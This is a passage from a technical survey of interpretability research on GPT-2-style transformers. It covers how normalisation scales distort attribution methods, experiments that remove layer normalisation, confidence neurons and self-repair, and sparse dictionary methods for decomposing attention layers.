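which is a sum over pairs, like the attention score. When the components are nearly perpendicular, the terms with $k \neq l$ are individually small (though many of them can add up), and each component contributes roughly its own squared length divided by $d$. In the example, the two layers contribute 4.5 and 8 to a squared scale of 12.5. So we can say which features made the scale large on a given input. However, the model divides by the square root of this sum, and the contributions stop being additive at that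 step. A dictionary's reconstruction error also adds to the sum, even if it is perpendicular to every feature.

### Gradients and large changes

A gradient treats the scale differently from a frozen calculation, because differentiating RMSNorm also differentiates the divisor. For a small change $v$ in the stream, the output changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(v - \frac{x \cdot v}{\|x\|^2}\, x\Big).$$

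The bracket removes the part of $v$ that points along the stream. That part has no effect because lengthening the stream multiplies the numerator and the divisor by the same factor, so $(6, 8)$ has the same normalised output as $(3, 4)$. If $v$ is perpendicular to the stream, the second term in the bracket is zero, and the gradient is the same as it would be with the scale frozen.

For small changes the two methods usually come close to each other, since directions in high-dimensional spaces are mostly close to perpendicular. In GPT-2 Small, where the stream has 768 entries, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the stream. With large changes they can disagree badly, and either can be wrong:

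| Change to the stream | True output | Frozen scale | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove (3, 0) from (3, 4) | (0, 1.414) | (0, 1.131) | (0.305, 1.539) |
| Replace (5, 0) by (0, 5) | (0, 1.414) | (0, 1.414) | (1.414, 1.414) |
| Halve (3, 4) | (0.849, 1.131) | (0.424, 0.566) | (0.849, 1.131) |

The gradient estimate goes wrong when a whole stream is replaced, as in the second row. The change there is $(-5, 5)$. The $-5$ lies along the old stream, so the gradient gives it no effect, and the estimate adds the new content without removing the old. Freezing happens to be exact here because the two streams have the same length.

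The third row matters when two components do the same job. If two layers each write $(1.5, 2)$, removing one halves the stream but leaves the output unchanged. Freezing the normalisation scale attributes half of the output to each layer. The gradient attributes zero to each, which is correct for removing either one alone. But it also predicts no change from removing both, which would leave nothing in the stream.

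These errors affect a common research method. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt, insert an activation recorded on another prompt, and measure how the output changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a much faster version that estimates all such changes from gradients. On a task in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two names comes next, the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and bad for the whole residual stream. He had expected the method to work almost perfectly on the stream near the final layer, since what remains of the computation there is nearly linear, and he blamed layer normalisation when it didn't. (It can't be the whole explanation for such errors, because Baroni and colleagues saw no improvement on this task after removing normalisation from the same model.)

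Nanda suggests treating the scales as constants when taking gradients. He considers this principled if the model doesn't use normalisation to compute anything, and "pretty broken" if it does.

### Scales inside attention scores

Normalisation also affects where heads attend. Under RMSNorm, with the gains folded into the matrix $M$, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} M\, x_j}{r_i\, r_j} ,$$

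where $r_i$ is the scale at the query position and $r_j$ the scale at the key position. The numerator is the bilinear form that expands into feature pairs. The two divisors depend on everything in the stream at their positions, including features that the head otherwise ignores. (Rotary embeddings insert a rotation into the numerator and don't affect the divisors.)

The query-side scale divides all the scores of one query, so it acts like a temperature, making the softmax flatter or sharper. Suppose a head can attend to two positions with scores 4 and 0, which gives the first a weight of 0.982. If the query-side scale doubles while the numerators stay the same, the scores become 2 and 0, and the weight falls to 0.881. The scale changes how strongly the head prefers one position to another, but not the order of the positions. All heads in the layer share the scale, so a feature at the query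 position can flatten many attention patterns at once without forming a relevant pair with any key-side feature.

A change in the key-side scale alters the score of only one position for a given query, which can change how the positions rank. If two positions both have a score of 4, each gets a weight of 0.5. Doubling the first position's scale lowers its score to 2 and its weight to 0.119. A negative score would instead rise towards zero. The key-side scale also divides the value that the head moves from that position, so a long stream vector at a position with a positive score gets less attention and has its content shrunk more.

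In the formula for standard LayerNorm, terms that contain the bias lack one or both divisors, so the query-side scale is no longer a pure temperature.

Some models normalise the queries and keys again, after multiplying the stream by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The first scale then cancels, at least if the queries and keys have no biases, because it multiplies a whole query or key by one number and the second normalisation removes that factor. The new divisors are the root mean squares of the query and the key. This helps interpretability because features that $W_Q$ ignores can no longer change the temperature. But every head now has its own query-side and key-side scales, so there are many more numbers to explain.

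### Evidence that normalisation can compute

Toy models that Winsor published in 2022 show that layer normalisation can do more than keep numbers in a convenient range, so freezing it could lose something that matters. Heimersheim cites them as evidence that layer normalisation can serve as a network's only nonlinearity.

The toy models combine normalisation with two linear steps. The first stretches the data in one direction. For points on a circle of radius 1, multiplying the horizontal coordinate by 5 and then scaling each point back to length 1 moves a point with horizontal coordinate 0.5 to about 0.94, and moves most other points towards $-1$ or $1$. This roughly computes the sign of a number, and could turn a temperature into "hot" or "cold". The second step shifts the data. Adding 2 to the horizontal coordinate before scaling back moves the points at $-1$ and $1$ to 1, and a point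 at 0 to 0.89. This behaves somewhat like an absolute value, and could separate extreme temperatures from ordinary ones. Small networks that stacked such steps learned to separate two interleaved spirals and to sort the regions of a sphere cut into eight parts.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. In two or three dimensions, each coordinate makes up a large share of a vector's length, so the nonlinearity is strong, whereas a single feature in a large residual stream usually makes up a small share. The toy networks also have a trained linear layer before each normalisation, which can stretch or shift the data to suit that step. In a transformer, earlier layers would have to write the stretch or shift into the residual stream, where all later layers would receive it too.

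Some evidence comes from real language models, though for an unusual use of normalisation. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce superposition by giving MLPs a new activation function, $\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$. It roughly preserves a large value in a single neuron and shrinks patterns spread over many neurons, which should push the model to give each feature its own neuron. The neurons became easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding an extra LayerNorm directly after the activation function restored performance.

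"Softmax Linear Units" suggests that the extra normalisation may undo part of SoLU's intended effect. For example, SoLU shrinks the spread-out pattern $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ to about $(0.44, -0.06, 0.44, -0.06)$, and LayerNorm turns this back into $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. In general, the softmax denominator scales every activation by the same factor, which LayerNorm cancels when it divides by the scale. LayerNorm could therefore restore features in superposition to full size after SoLU has shrunk them.

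To check this, they compared the texts that activated various neurons before and after the normalisation. Neurons that had looked interpretable responded to many more unrelated texts afterwards. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by hand for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", and found that the unrelated ones mostly had low activations. He knew which examples were which, and the paper warns that this might have biased the result. The improved performance is also ambiguous, because an extra LayerNorm can make training easier. And this LayerNorm sits inside the MLP, so the result doesn't show that the usual normalisation of the residual stream has a similar effect. But it is a reason not to dismiss features just because their activations are small before normalisation.

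### One number per position

The first argument for freezing the scale is that it can carry little information, since it is one number per position at each normalisation step, while the stream has hundreds or thousands of entries. Heimersheim adds that in GPT-2 the scale varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, where it tends to be much larger. The stream grows with depth, but each layer could have its own constant to account for this. If those constants described the model well, the division would fold into the weights like the gain and need no separate explanation.

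The usual kind of freezing doesn't need a claim this strong, because it takes each scale from the prompt under study. Replacing the scale with an average over many prompts changes the model. When Heimersheim did this to all the normalisation layers of GPT-2 Small at once, the model broke and could not be repaired. Small variations in the scale may matter when they occur in every layer, or the exceptional tokens may cause most of the damage.

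So measuring how much the scale varies can't show whether it carries useful information. A better test would be to run a model on one prompt with the scales from another, changing one normalisation layer at a time and leaving out the exceptional tokens. If the scale carries no useful information, the predictions should hardly depend on which prompt supplied it. If they do, one could then look for components that matter mainly because they change the scale. "Confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, are one candidate. Fine-tuning a model until it works with constant scales would show only that a model can do without the division, since the training might have moved the division's function into other layers.

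## Experiments that remove layer normalisation from trained models

Heimersheim made a trained GPT-2 Small work with constant scales in place of the ones layer normalisation computes from each input. These constants can be folded into the model's weights. Before that, the only language models without normalisation were tiny.

Replacing all the scales at once had ruined the model, so he replaced them one at a time and trained briefly after each change. The loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) sometimes jumped to about 20 and then recovered. He handled the normalisation before each attention layer in two parts, one for queries and keys and one for values, because the model was more sensitive to changes in the values. The first token and end-of-text tokens, which have much larger scales, kept a separate constant until near the end. The procedure used about 500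 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU.

On OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for this training, the best version without normalisation had a loss of 3.000. A control model that kept its normalisation and had the same extra training had a loss of 2.966. The control is a fairer comparison than the original model, which had a loss of 3.095 but no extra training on that text. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 without normalisation and 2.850 for the control. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by 0.05. He takes the result as evidence that freezing the scales probably hides little of importance.

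### All four sizes of GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to the whole GPT-2 family, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. Each removal replaces the scale $\sigma$ with a single number, the average scale over the batch of training text at the moment of removal. For the two larger models, they use a running average over batches instead. They first remove the normalisation before the MLPs, from the first layer to the last, then do the same for queries and keys, then for values, and finally remove the normalisation before the unembedding. GPT-2 Small needs 37 removals, two or three training steps apart, followed by about 200 more steps.

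They also add an auxiliary loss that evens out the scales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_i\big[(\sigma_i - \hat\sigma)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the scale at position $i$ just before the unembedding and $\hat\sigma$ is the average over ordinary positions. The first token and end-of-text tokens don't count towards $\hat\sigma$, but the penalty applies to them too, so training pulls their scales towards the rest. An early version without this penalty worked on GPT-2 Small and failed on larger models. The procedure therefore does more than let the model get used to a constant. It also trains the model to have scales that a constant describes well.

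| Model | Version | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| | Fine-tuned control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| | Without normalisation | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Medium | Original | 2.815 | 2.516 | 2.539 |
| | Fine-tuned control | 2.739 | 2.575 | 2.572 |
| | Without normalisation | 2.764 | 2.658 | 2.635 |
| Large | Original | 2.662 | 2.532 | 2.435 |
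| | Fine-tuned control | 2.624 | 2.623 | 2.507 |
| | Without normalisation | 2.638 | 2.750 | 2.516 |
| XL | Original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
| | Fine-tuned control | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| | Without normalisation | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |

The filtered version of The Pile leaves out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. On OpenWebText, the models without normalisation are between 0.014 and 0.067 worse than the controls. On the filtered Pile, they are up to 0.096 worse than the original models, but part of this comes from the extra training on OpenWebText, which also made the controls worse. For GPT-2 Large, the extra training accounts for most of the difference, since the control is 0.073 worse than the original and removing normalisation adds only 0.008.

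Training for longer did not close the gap to the control, so normalisation seems to bring a small, lasting benefit. The procedure scaled well. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only about 2.6 times as much training text (roughly 410 million tokens against 160 million).

The loss of 130 for GPT-2 XL on the unfiltered Pile comes from three of the 10,000 texts. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. In each of the three texts, the high losses began just after a line break, at a character such as a tab or a form feed, and the loss on single tokens later reached as much as 5 million. Baroni and colleagues note that these character combinations did not occur in the training text.

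Losses of this size are impossible in the original model because the final normalisation gives every stream vector the same length before the gain, which limits the size of the logits. With a constant divisor, an unusually long stream vector produces unusually large logits. The control model handled the same texts without trouble, so normalisation appears to protect GPT-2 XL against unfamiliar input, an effect that average loss on ordinary text does not show.

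### Two attribution methods, tested without normalisation

Models without normalisation allow a test of how much error normalisation causes in common interpretability methods. One of these is direct logit attribution, which uses the recorded scale to estimate a component's direct effect on the logits. Let $r$ be the final residual stream (centred, and with the gain folded into the unembedding matrix $W_U$), $c$ the component's output, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ the scale of a vector. The method computes the left-hand quantity below, and the direct effect is the right-hand one:

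$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = W_U\,\frac{c}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad \mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U\left(\frac{r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{r-c}{\sigma(r-c)}\right).$$

Baroni and colleagues computed both for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts, using the logit of the correct next token. They measured the error as the average absolute difference between the two, divided by the average size of the direct effect. It was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the fine-tuned control and zero in the model without normalisation.

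The zero follows from algebra, since the two formulas are identical when $\sigma$ is constant. The 49% is more useful. It means that in an ordinary GPT-2 Small, estimating the effect of removing a head by freezing only the last scale gives an error about half the typical size of that effect.

The other method is attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut for activation patching. If $f$ measures the model's preference between two answers, and $a$ is an activation that takes the value $a_{\mathrm{corr}}$ on one prompt and $a_{\mathrm{clean}}$ on another, the method estimates the effect of inserting the second value into the first run as

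$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\mathrm{corr}}) \cdot (a_{\mathrm{clean}} - a_{\mathrm{corr}}).$$

The estimate would be exact if everything after $a$ were linear. Nanda had blamed layer normalisation for the method's poor results on the whole residual stream, so Baroni and colleagues tested the method on the residual stream at the input to every block of GPT-2 Small, using 480 prompts for the same two-name task. For each layer, they subtracted the total error in the model without normalisation from the total error in the control, so a positive difference would mean that removing normalisation improved the estimates. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removal made the estimates very slightly worse, if it changed them at all.

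Normalisation was therefore probably not the main source of the error. The remaining candidates are the attention softmax and the MLPs. However, the extra training used to remove normalisation could have made other layers more nonlinear, which would hide a real improvement. Comparing gradients within the unmodified model, taken once through the normalisation scales and once with the scales held constant, would avoid that problem. The test also covers only one task and the smallest model.

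### Changes inside the edited models

Removing normalisation eliminates the unusually long stream vector at the first token. In the original GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer. Without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it.

Many heads put much of their attention on the first token when they have nothing useful to attend to, a pattern called an attention sink. Earlier work had linked these sinks to the length of the first token's vector. Baroni and colleagues counted the heads in which the first token receives at least 30% of the attention, and found that their share fell from 55.3% in the original model to 45.3% in the edited one. This drop is much smaller than the drop in the vector's length, so most sinks don't depend on an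 unusually long vector. It also means that some attention patterns differ between the two models, so studying one to learn about the other could mislead researchers.

The edited models are also too confident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which means the model concentrated its probability on fewer tokens. The calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (Baroni and colleagues print the first figure as 0.0019, almost certainly a misprint, since their confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) The effect is much weaker in GPT-2 XL, where the calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025 and the model without normalisation had slightly higher entropy than the control.

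One possible cause is the training itself. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) explains that the final normalisation stops a model from lowering its loss by lengthening the stream. Without it, lengthening the stream widens the gaps between logits, which lowers the loss whenever the correct token is already ahead, so training keeps pushing the logits up. The paper calls this "logit chasing" and prevents it with a penalty that ties the scale to a fixed target. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues uses a target that moves with the model's average, so it evens out the scales without fixing their overall size.

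### Confidence neurons

Another likely cause of the overconfidence is that the confidence neurons in the last MLP, also called entropy neurons, depend on the normalisation scale to work. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix almost ignores about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, and that the confidence neurons write almost entirely into those. Writing there barely changes the logits directly, but it lengthens the stream vector and so increases the final scale, which shrinks all the logits together.

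Suppose the model's top token has a logit 5 higher than that of the only serious alternative. If a confidence neuron raises the normalisation scale by 25%, the gap shrinks to 4, and the alternative's probability rises from 0.7% to 1.8%. The loss rises by about 0.01 if the top token is correct and falls by about 1 if the alternative is correct. The ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through the final scale. They replaced the neuron's activity with its average value and recorded the change in loss, once with the scale free to change and once with it held at its original value. The two results hardly differed for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but differed a lot for six selected confidence neurons, some of which had almost no effect when the scale was fixed. About 80% of the effect of confidence neurons passed through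 the scale in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain this variation, and have some evidence that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, enlarges the set of ignored dimensions.

These neurons are active on ordinary text. When a passage occurs twice, induction heads let the model predict the second occurrence very confidently, and one confidence neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes more active and reduces that confidence. Limiting that neuron's activity to its average from the first occurrence lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Redirecting the attention of three induction heads to the first token made the neuron much less active, so these heads appear to drive it.

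Baroni and colleagues found the same top three confidence neurons in all versions of GPT-2 Medium. In the original, setting all three to their average activity lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. The same change had no effect in the model without normalisation. The neurons still wrote into the same ignored dimensions, but they could not affect the scale because it was constant.

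Disabling the three confidence neurons in the control model made its entropy match that of the edited GPT-2 Small, but a difference in loss of about 0.06 remained, nearly all of the gap between the two models on that text. The absence of these neurons could explain the edited model's lower entropy, but not why it predicts less well.

### Self-repair through the scale

The layer normalisation scale also affects experiments that remove a component to measure how much the model depends on it. The output often changes by less than the component's direct effect because later parts of the model compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant.

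Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the compensating, and found that the final normalisation does some of it. If a head in the last layer is the only thing that changes, and the scale goes from $S$ to $S'$, then the logit of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

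where $\mathrm{logit}$ is the original value and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old scale. Suppose the logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A change of 2% in the scale has repaired more than half of the damage.

Removing a head usually makes the scale smaller, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it mattered most. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. In this model, each layer's MLP works in parallel with its attention heads, so only the final normalisation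 comes after a last-layer head. Setting such a head to zero could raise the correct logit even when the head had been helping.

Across several models, they put the contribution of the scale at around 30%, both as a share of a head's direct effect and as a rough upper limit on the share of self-repair. These are different quantities, and they warn that the first shows only that the effect exists and is not a precise measurement.

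Unlike the work on confidence neurons, this is not evidence that a model uses the scale in normal operation. Rushing and Nanda regard this part of self-repair as a side effect of removing components, which puts the model in states that perhaps no input would produce. They suggest holding the scale constant during such experiments, or at least not replacing the removed components' outputs with zeros.

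This matters for the 49% error in direct logit attribution, which was measured against the effect of replacing a head's output with zeros. Direct logit attribution is badly wrong about what would happen without the head. But the frozen scale may be the better choice for measuring how the head's output contributed to the logit on the original run, in which case part of the 49% comes from removing the head.

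### Is normalisation dispensable?

These experiments may show that trained models hardly need normalisation. Four models of very different sizes worked without it after a small amount of extra training, with loss rising by a few hundredths. If normalisation did a large part of the computation, removing it would probably have raised the loss more and required more training to recover. Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling".

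On the other reading, the edited model is a different model that happens to predict about as well. Its first-token vectors have lost their unusual length, fewer of its heads attend to the first token, and its confidence neurons no longer work. The unmodified model cannot run with constant scales at all. Heimersheim says himself that nobody knows whether findings about the edited model would hold for the original, although he takes some encouragement from the transfer of other interpretability techniques. (Retraining a model to use fewer attention connections raises the same question.)

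The two readings are compatible, since the first is about what models like GPT-2 can do and the second is about how a particular model works. The experiments support the first fairly well, at least for ordinary text and this one family of models. They give much weaker support to the claim that freezing the scales in the original model loses nothing important. About 80% of the effect of GPT-2 Small's confidence neurons passes through the scale, which an explanation with a frozen scale would omit.

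Confidence neurons rarely change which token a model ranks highest, so an explanation of why it ranked "Paris" above "Rome" can probably leave them out. But they have to be included in an explanation of why it gave "Paris" a probability of 60% rather than 90%. The measurements on these neurons cover only the final normalisation scale, so it is still unknown whether the scales before the attention layers and MLPs do anything similar.

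The edited GPT-2 models are still attractive to someone who wants a complete explanation of at least one capable language model. They have no layer normalisation, which is one of the two obstacles, and the explanation would be true of a real model. A direct comparison of features and circuits before and after the removal is missing. It would show how much of that explanation also applies to the original models.

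### Newer removals and models trained without normalisation

Baroni and colleagues left more recent model families to future work, and the two 2026 papers that take up the method also report on models of GPT-2's size or smaller. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* gradually replaces the usual division with a learned constant. Its results on GPT-2 are competitive with earlier removals, and folding the constants into the weights made text generation up to 1.18 times as fast. This speedup gives developers a reason to remove normalisation even if they don't care about interpretability.

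*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes normalisation so that an automatic solver can check claims about a model's circuits. Its model already replaces softmax with sparsemax, which gives many positions a weight of exactly zero. Removing all 25 normalisation steps over 1.3 billion tokens of training raised the loss by only 0.0087, to 3.206. This increase is measured against the model before the extra training, so the true effect may be somewhat larger. The paper also reports training from scratch with a substitute called BandNorm, which gave a loss 0.11 higher. Some of the solver's checks were left incomplete with BandNorm, but not when normalisation was removed.

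Training a large model without any normalisation from the start would avoid the question of whether an edited model resembles the original. Baroni and colleagues expect this to work only for small language models. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) gets around the difficulty with Dynamic Tanh, which replaces each normalisation layer with

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = g \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + b,$$

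where $\alpha$ is a learned number. The function tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so it leaves small entries almost in proportion and squashes extreme ones. It acts on each entry of the vector separately and computes no mean or standard deviation. The idea came from the observation that trained normalisation layers often have input-output curves that look like a tanh. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely SAE features interact in toy language models, takes the success of Dynamic Tanh as a hint that normalisation helps mainly by squashing activations. A later replacement called Derf uses a different S-shaped curve, and *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that it does better than LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA.

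Dynamic Tanh does little for interpretability, and Baroni and colleagues object that it is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands. It does transform each entry of the stream independently of the others. But a feature is usually a direction spread over many entries, so two features often share entries, and their combined effect on a shared entry isn't the sum of their separate effects. If $\alpha$ is 1 and each feature adds 1 to an entry, tanh gives 0.96 for both together and 0.76 for either alone. Removing one feature therefore lowers the result by 0.20, while removing both lowers it by 0.96.

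Freezing Dynamic Tanh also requires more constants than freezing layer normalisation. To treat it as linear on one prompt, a researcher has to record the ratio of output to input for every entry. In a model as wide as GPT-2 Small, that means 768 constants per position at each step, instead of one.

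## Learned dictionaries that split attention layers into simpler units

A GPT-2 without normalisation still has all its attention layers. Several groups have tried to build sparse substitutes for these layers, similar to transcoders for MLPs. These substitutes must move information between token positions, and nobody knows in advance what the natural units inside an attention layer are.

### Why a head may be the wrong unit

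Attention heads are the obvious candidates for simpler units, since the architecture already divides each attention layer into them. Some, such as induction heads, have one clear job, but most don't. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an inspection of GPT-2's heads which it says failed to interpret more than 90% of them. Even heads that researchers named after one job often do others. Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also help with acronyms and copying.

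According to the attention superposition hypothesis, the real units of attention behaviour are smaller and more numerous than heads. An attention unit is a rule for moving one kind of information between certain pairs of tokens, such as copying a surname from its earlier occurrence. A model could spread one unit over several heads and use each head for several units, much as it packs more features into the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. This is at least possible, since He and colleagues point to a toy model in which two heads carry five known units.

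If the hypothesis is right, a single head's attention pattern can be misleading. Suppose that, for one query, head A gives three earlier positions the weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while head B gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose A also writes a feature into the residual stream with a factor of 1, and B writes the same feature with a factor of −1. Together they add 0.6 times the feature's activity at the first position and subtract 0.6 times its activity at the third. The contributions from the second position cancel, so it has no effect even though both heads give it a weight of 0.4.

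### SAEs on attention outputs

Instead of analysing each head separately, researchers can train an SAE on the summed output of all the heads in an attention layer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reports that this gives sparse, interpretable features in models of up to 2 billion parameters. Some respond to long-range context, some to short-range context, and some to induction.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* tested its SAE features on GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads involved, and the paper used the features to describe more precisely what those heads contribute. To check that the features keep the information the task needs, researchers replaced a layer's attention output with the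 SAE's reconstruction. Performance stayed almost intact with the best SAEs, which were in the early and middle layers, but the replacement damaged it in the first layer and the later layers. An account of the whole circuit in terms of these features would therefore be incomplete at the first layer and the later layers.

Researchers can also trace an SAE feature back to heads and positions. If $f^{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction that the feature detects, its input (apart from a constant) splits exactly:

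$$f^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot \sum_h \mathrm{head}^h_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big(f^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot W^h_{OV}\, y_j\big).$$

Each term on the right is what one head contributes from one earlier position. Several heads sometimes produce a feature together, and He and colleagues count this as evidence for attention superposition. They acknowledge that the argument depends on treating each SAE feature as a single meaningful unit.

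This formula takes the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ as given. An attention-output SAE is trained only on the layer's output, without its queries, keys or scores, so its features can't explain why a head attended where it did. The SAE gives a new description of what the layer writes, but the original model's entire QK circuit still computes the attention weights.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, added such features to Anthropic's attribution graphs. The graphs could then locate an attention step at a particular layer and position, where previously each edge had summed over all paths through heads. The researchers found this moderately useful, but less so than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. (They ask readers to treat all the results in *Progress on Attention* like preliminary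 experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.)

### The attention replacement layer

To explain attention patterns, a substitute has to compute them itself. Jermyn and colleagues tried this first, with what they called an attention replacement layer. They took a layer with many more heads than the original and trained it to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input. They wanted each new head to be one attention unit, so they also penalised complicated heads. After trying various penalties, they found that one of this form has the right properties in theory:

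$$\Big(\|W_{QK}\|_*\;\|W_{OV}\|_*\Big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1 .$$

Here $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The norm is larger when the matrix acts on more directions or acts on them more strongly.

A numerical example shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. Suppose every singular value is 1, $\beta$ is 0.75, and one head implements ten unrelated rules like "after 'keep … in', predict 'mind'". Both norms are then 10, and the penalty is $100^{0.75} = 31.6$. Ten heads with one rule each have a penalty of 1 per head, or 10 in total, so training favours splitting the head.

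An induction head should stay whole, because everything it copies depends on the same match. If it matches along ten directions and copies ten, its penalty is also 31.6. Splitting the copying among ten heads would repeat the match in each one and raise the total penalty to $10 \times 10^{0.75} = 56.2$. The unrelated rules would stay together if $\beta$ were below 1/2, and the induction head would break up if $\beta$ were above 1.

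The method produced some interpretable heads, including heads for specific word combinations and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues think this is most likely because they had not optimised the training well. They struggled to scale the layer to large numbers of heads, and they had many settings to choose and no clear measure for comparing them. They still believe the approach can work, though not easily.

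### Multitoken transcoders

Their next method, the multitoken transcoder, gives up on explaining attention patterns and borrows them from the original heads. It reads the residual stream at every position in a text and predicts either the output of the attention layer or the stream after the whole block. Apart from a constant, its prediction for position $i$ is

$$\hat o_i = \sum_u d_u \sum_{j \le i} P^u_{ij}\, z_{u,j}, \qquad P^u_{ij} = c_{u,0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h c_{u,h}\, A^h_{ij} .$$

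An encoder like an SAE's computes $z_{u,j}$, the activity of feature $u$ at position $j$, and $d_u$ is the direction that the feature writes. Each feature has its own attention pattern, $P^u$, which mixes the original heads' patterns using learned weights $c_{u,h}$. $P^u$ also includes $\delta_{ij}$, which is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so a feature's activity can stay at its position, as it would in an MLP. Because the mixing weights can be negative, one feature can describe what heads A and B do together in the earlier example.

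Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attends to surprising tokens, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Another writes with one sign when a text expresses negative sentiment just before a reversal, and with the opposite sign afterwards. The features for induction rely mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often have nearly identical mixing weights. A common type of feature attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The researchers aren't sure what these features do, but they might detect changes from one token to the next.

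To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a baseline in which each feature could use only one head. It needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection. They consider this moderate evidence for superposition. Superposition might not account for the whole difference, though, because a mixture of heads is more flexible than a single head, and a hard choice among heads may be more difficult to train.

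They also asked whether the information a unit moves can be studied separately from the positions it moves that information between. A head's weights divide into a QK circuit and an OV circuit, but the best features may not divide the same way. If they do, an ordinary SAE, which has no information about movement, should find features that describe attention as well as the multitoken features do. To test this, the researchers took SAE features and, in each context, followed the head that moved each feature most. The multitoken features were only slightly cleaner.

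A second comparison gave a clearer result. They trained an encoder purely as an SAE and, in interleaved steps that left the encoder unchanged, trained a separate decoder to move the encoder's features through single heads. These features were much harder to interpret than those of the single-head baseline. The combination did slightly better than the baseline when very few features were active and the error was high, but otherwise it was about as good or substantially worse. This suggests that features chosen without regard to movement are a poor basis for explaining attention, so there is reason to doubt any method that applies an existing residual-stream dictionary to attention.

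Multitoken transcoders replace the part of attention that determines what information moves, and take the attention patterns $A^h$ from the original model. They can show what information moves and where, but not why the patterns arise. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the model has to choose which answer to attend to, and Jermyn and colleagues remark that all the interesting logic is in that choice. They then tried QK diagonalisation, a separate method for explaining the patterns.

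### The size of an attention unit

A rule for one word combination needs to move information along only one direction, while induction has to copy many kinds of content. Some attention units might therefore have a single OV dimension and others many. The multitoken transcoder allows only one OV dimension per feature, so a unit with many should appear as a cluster of features that share the same mixing weights and differ only in what they move.

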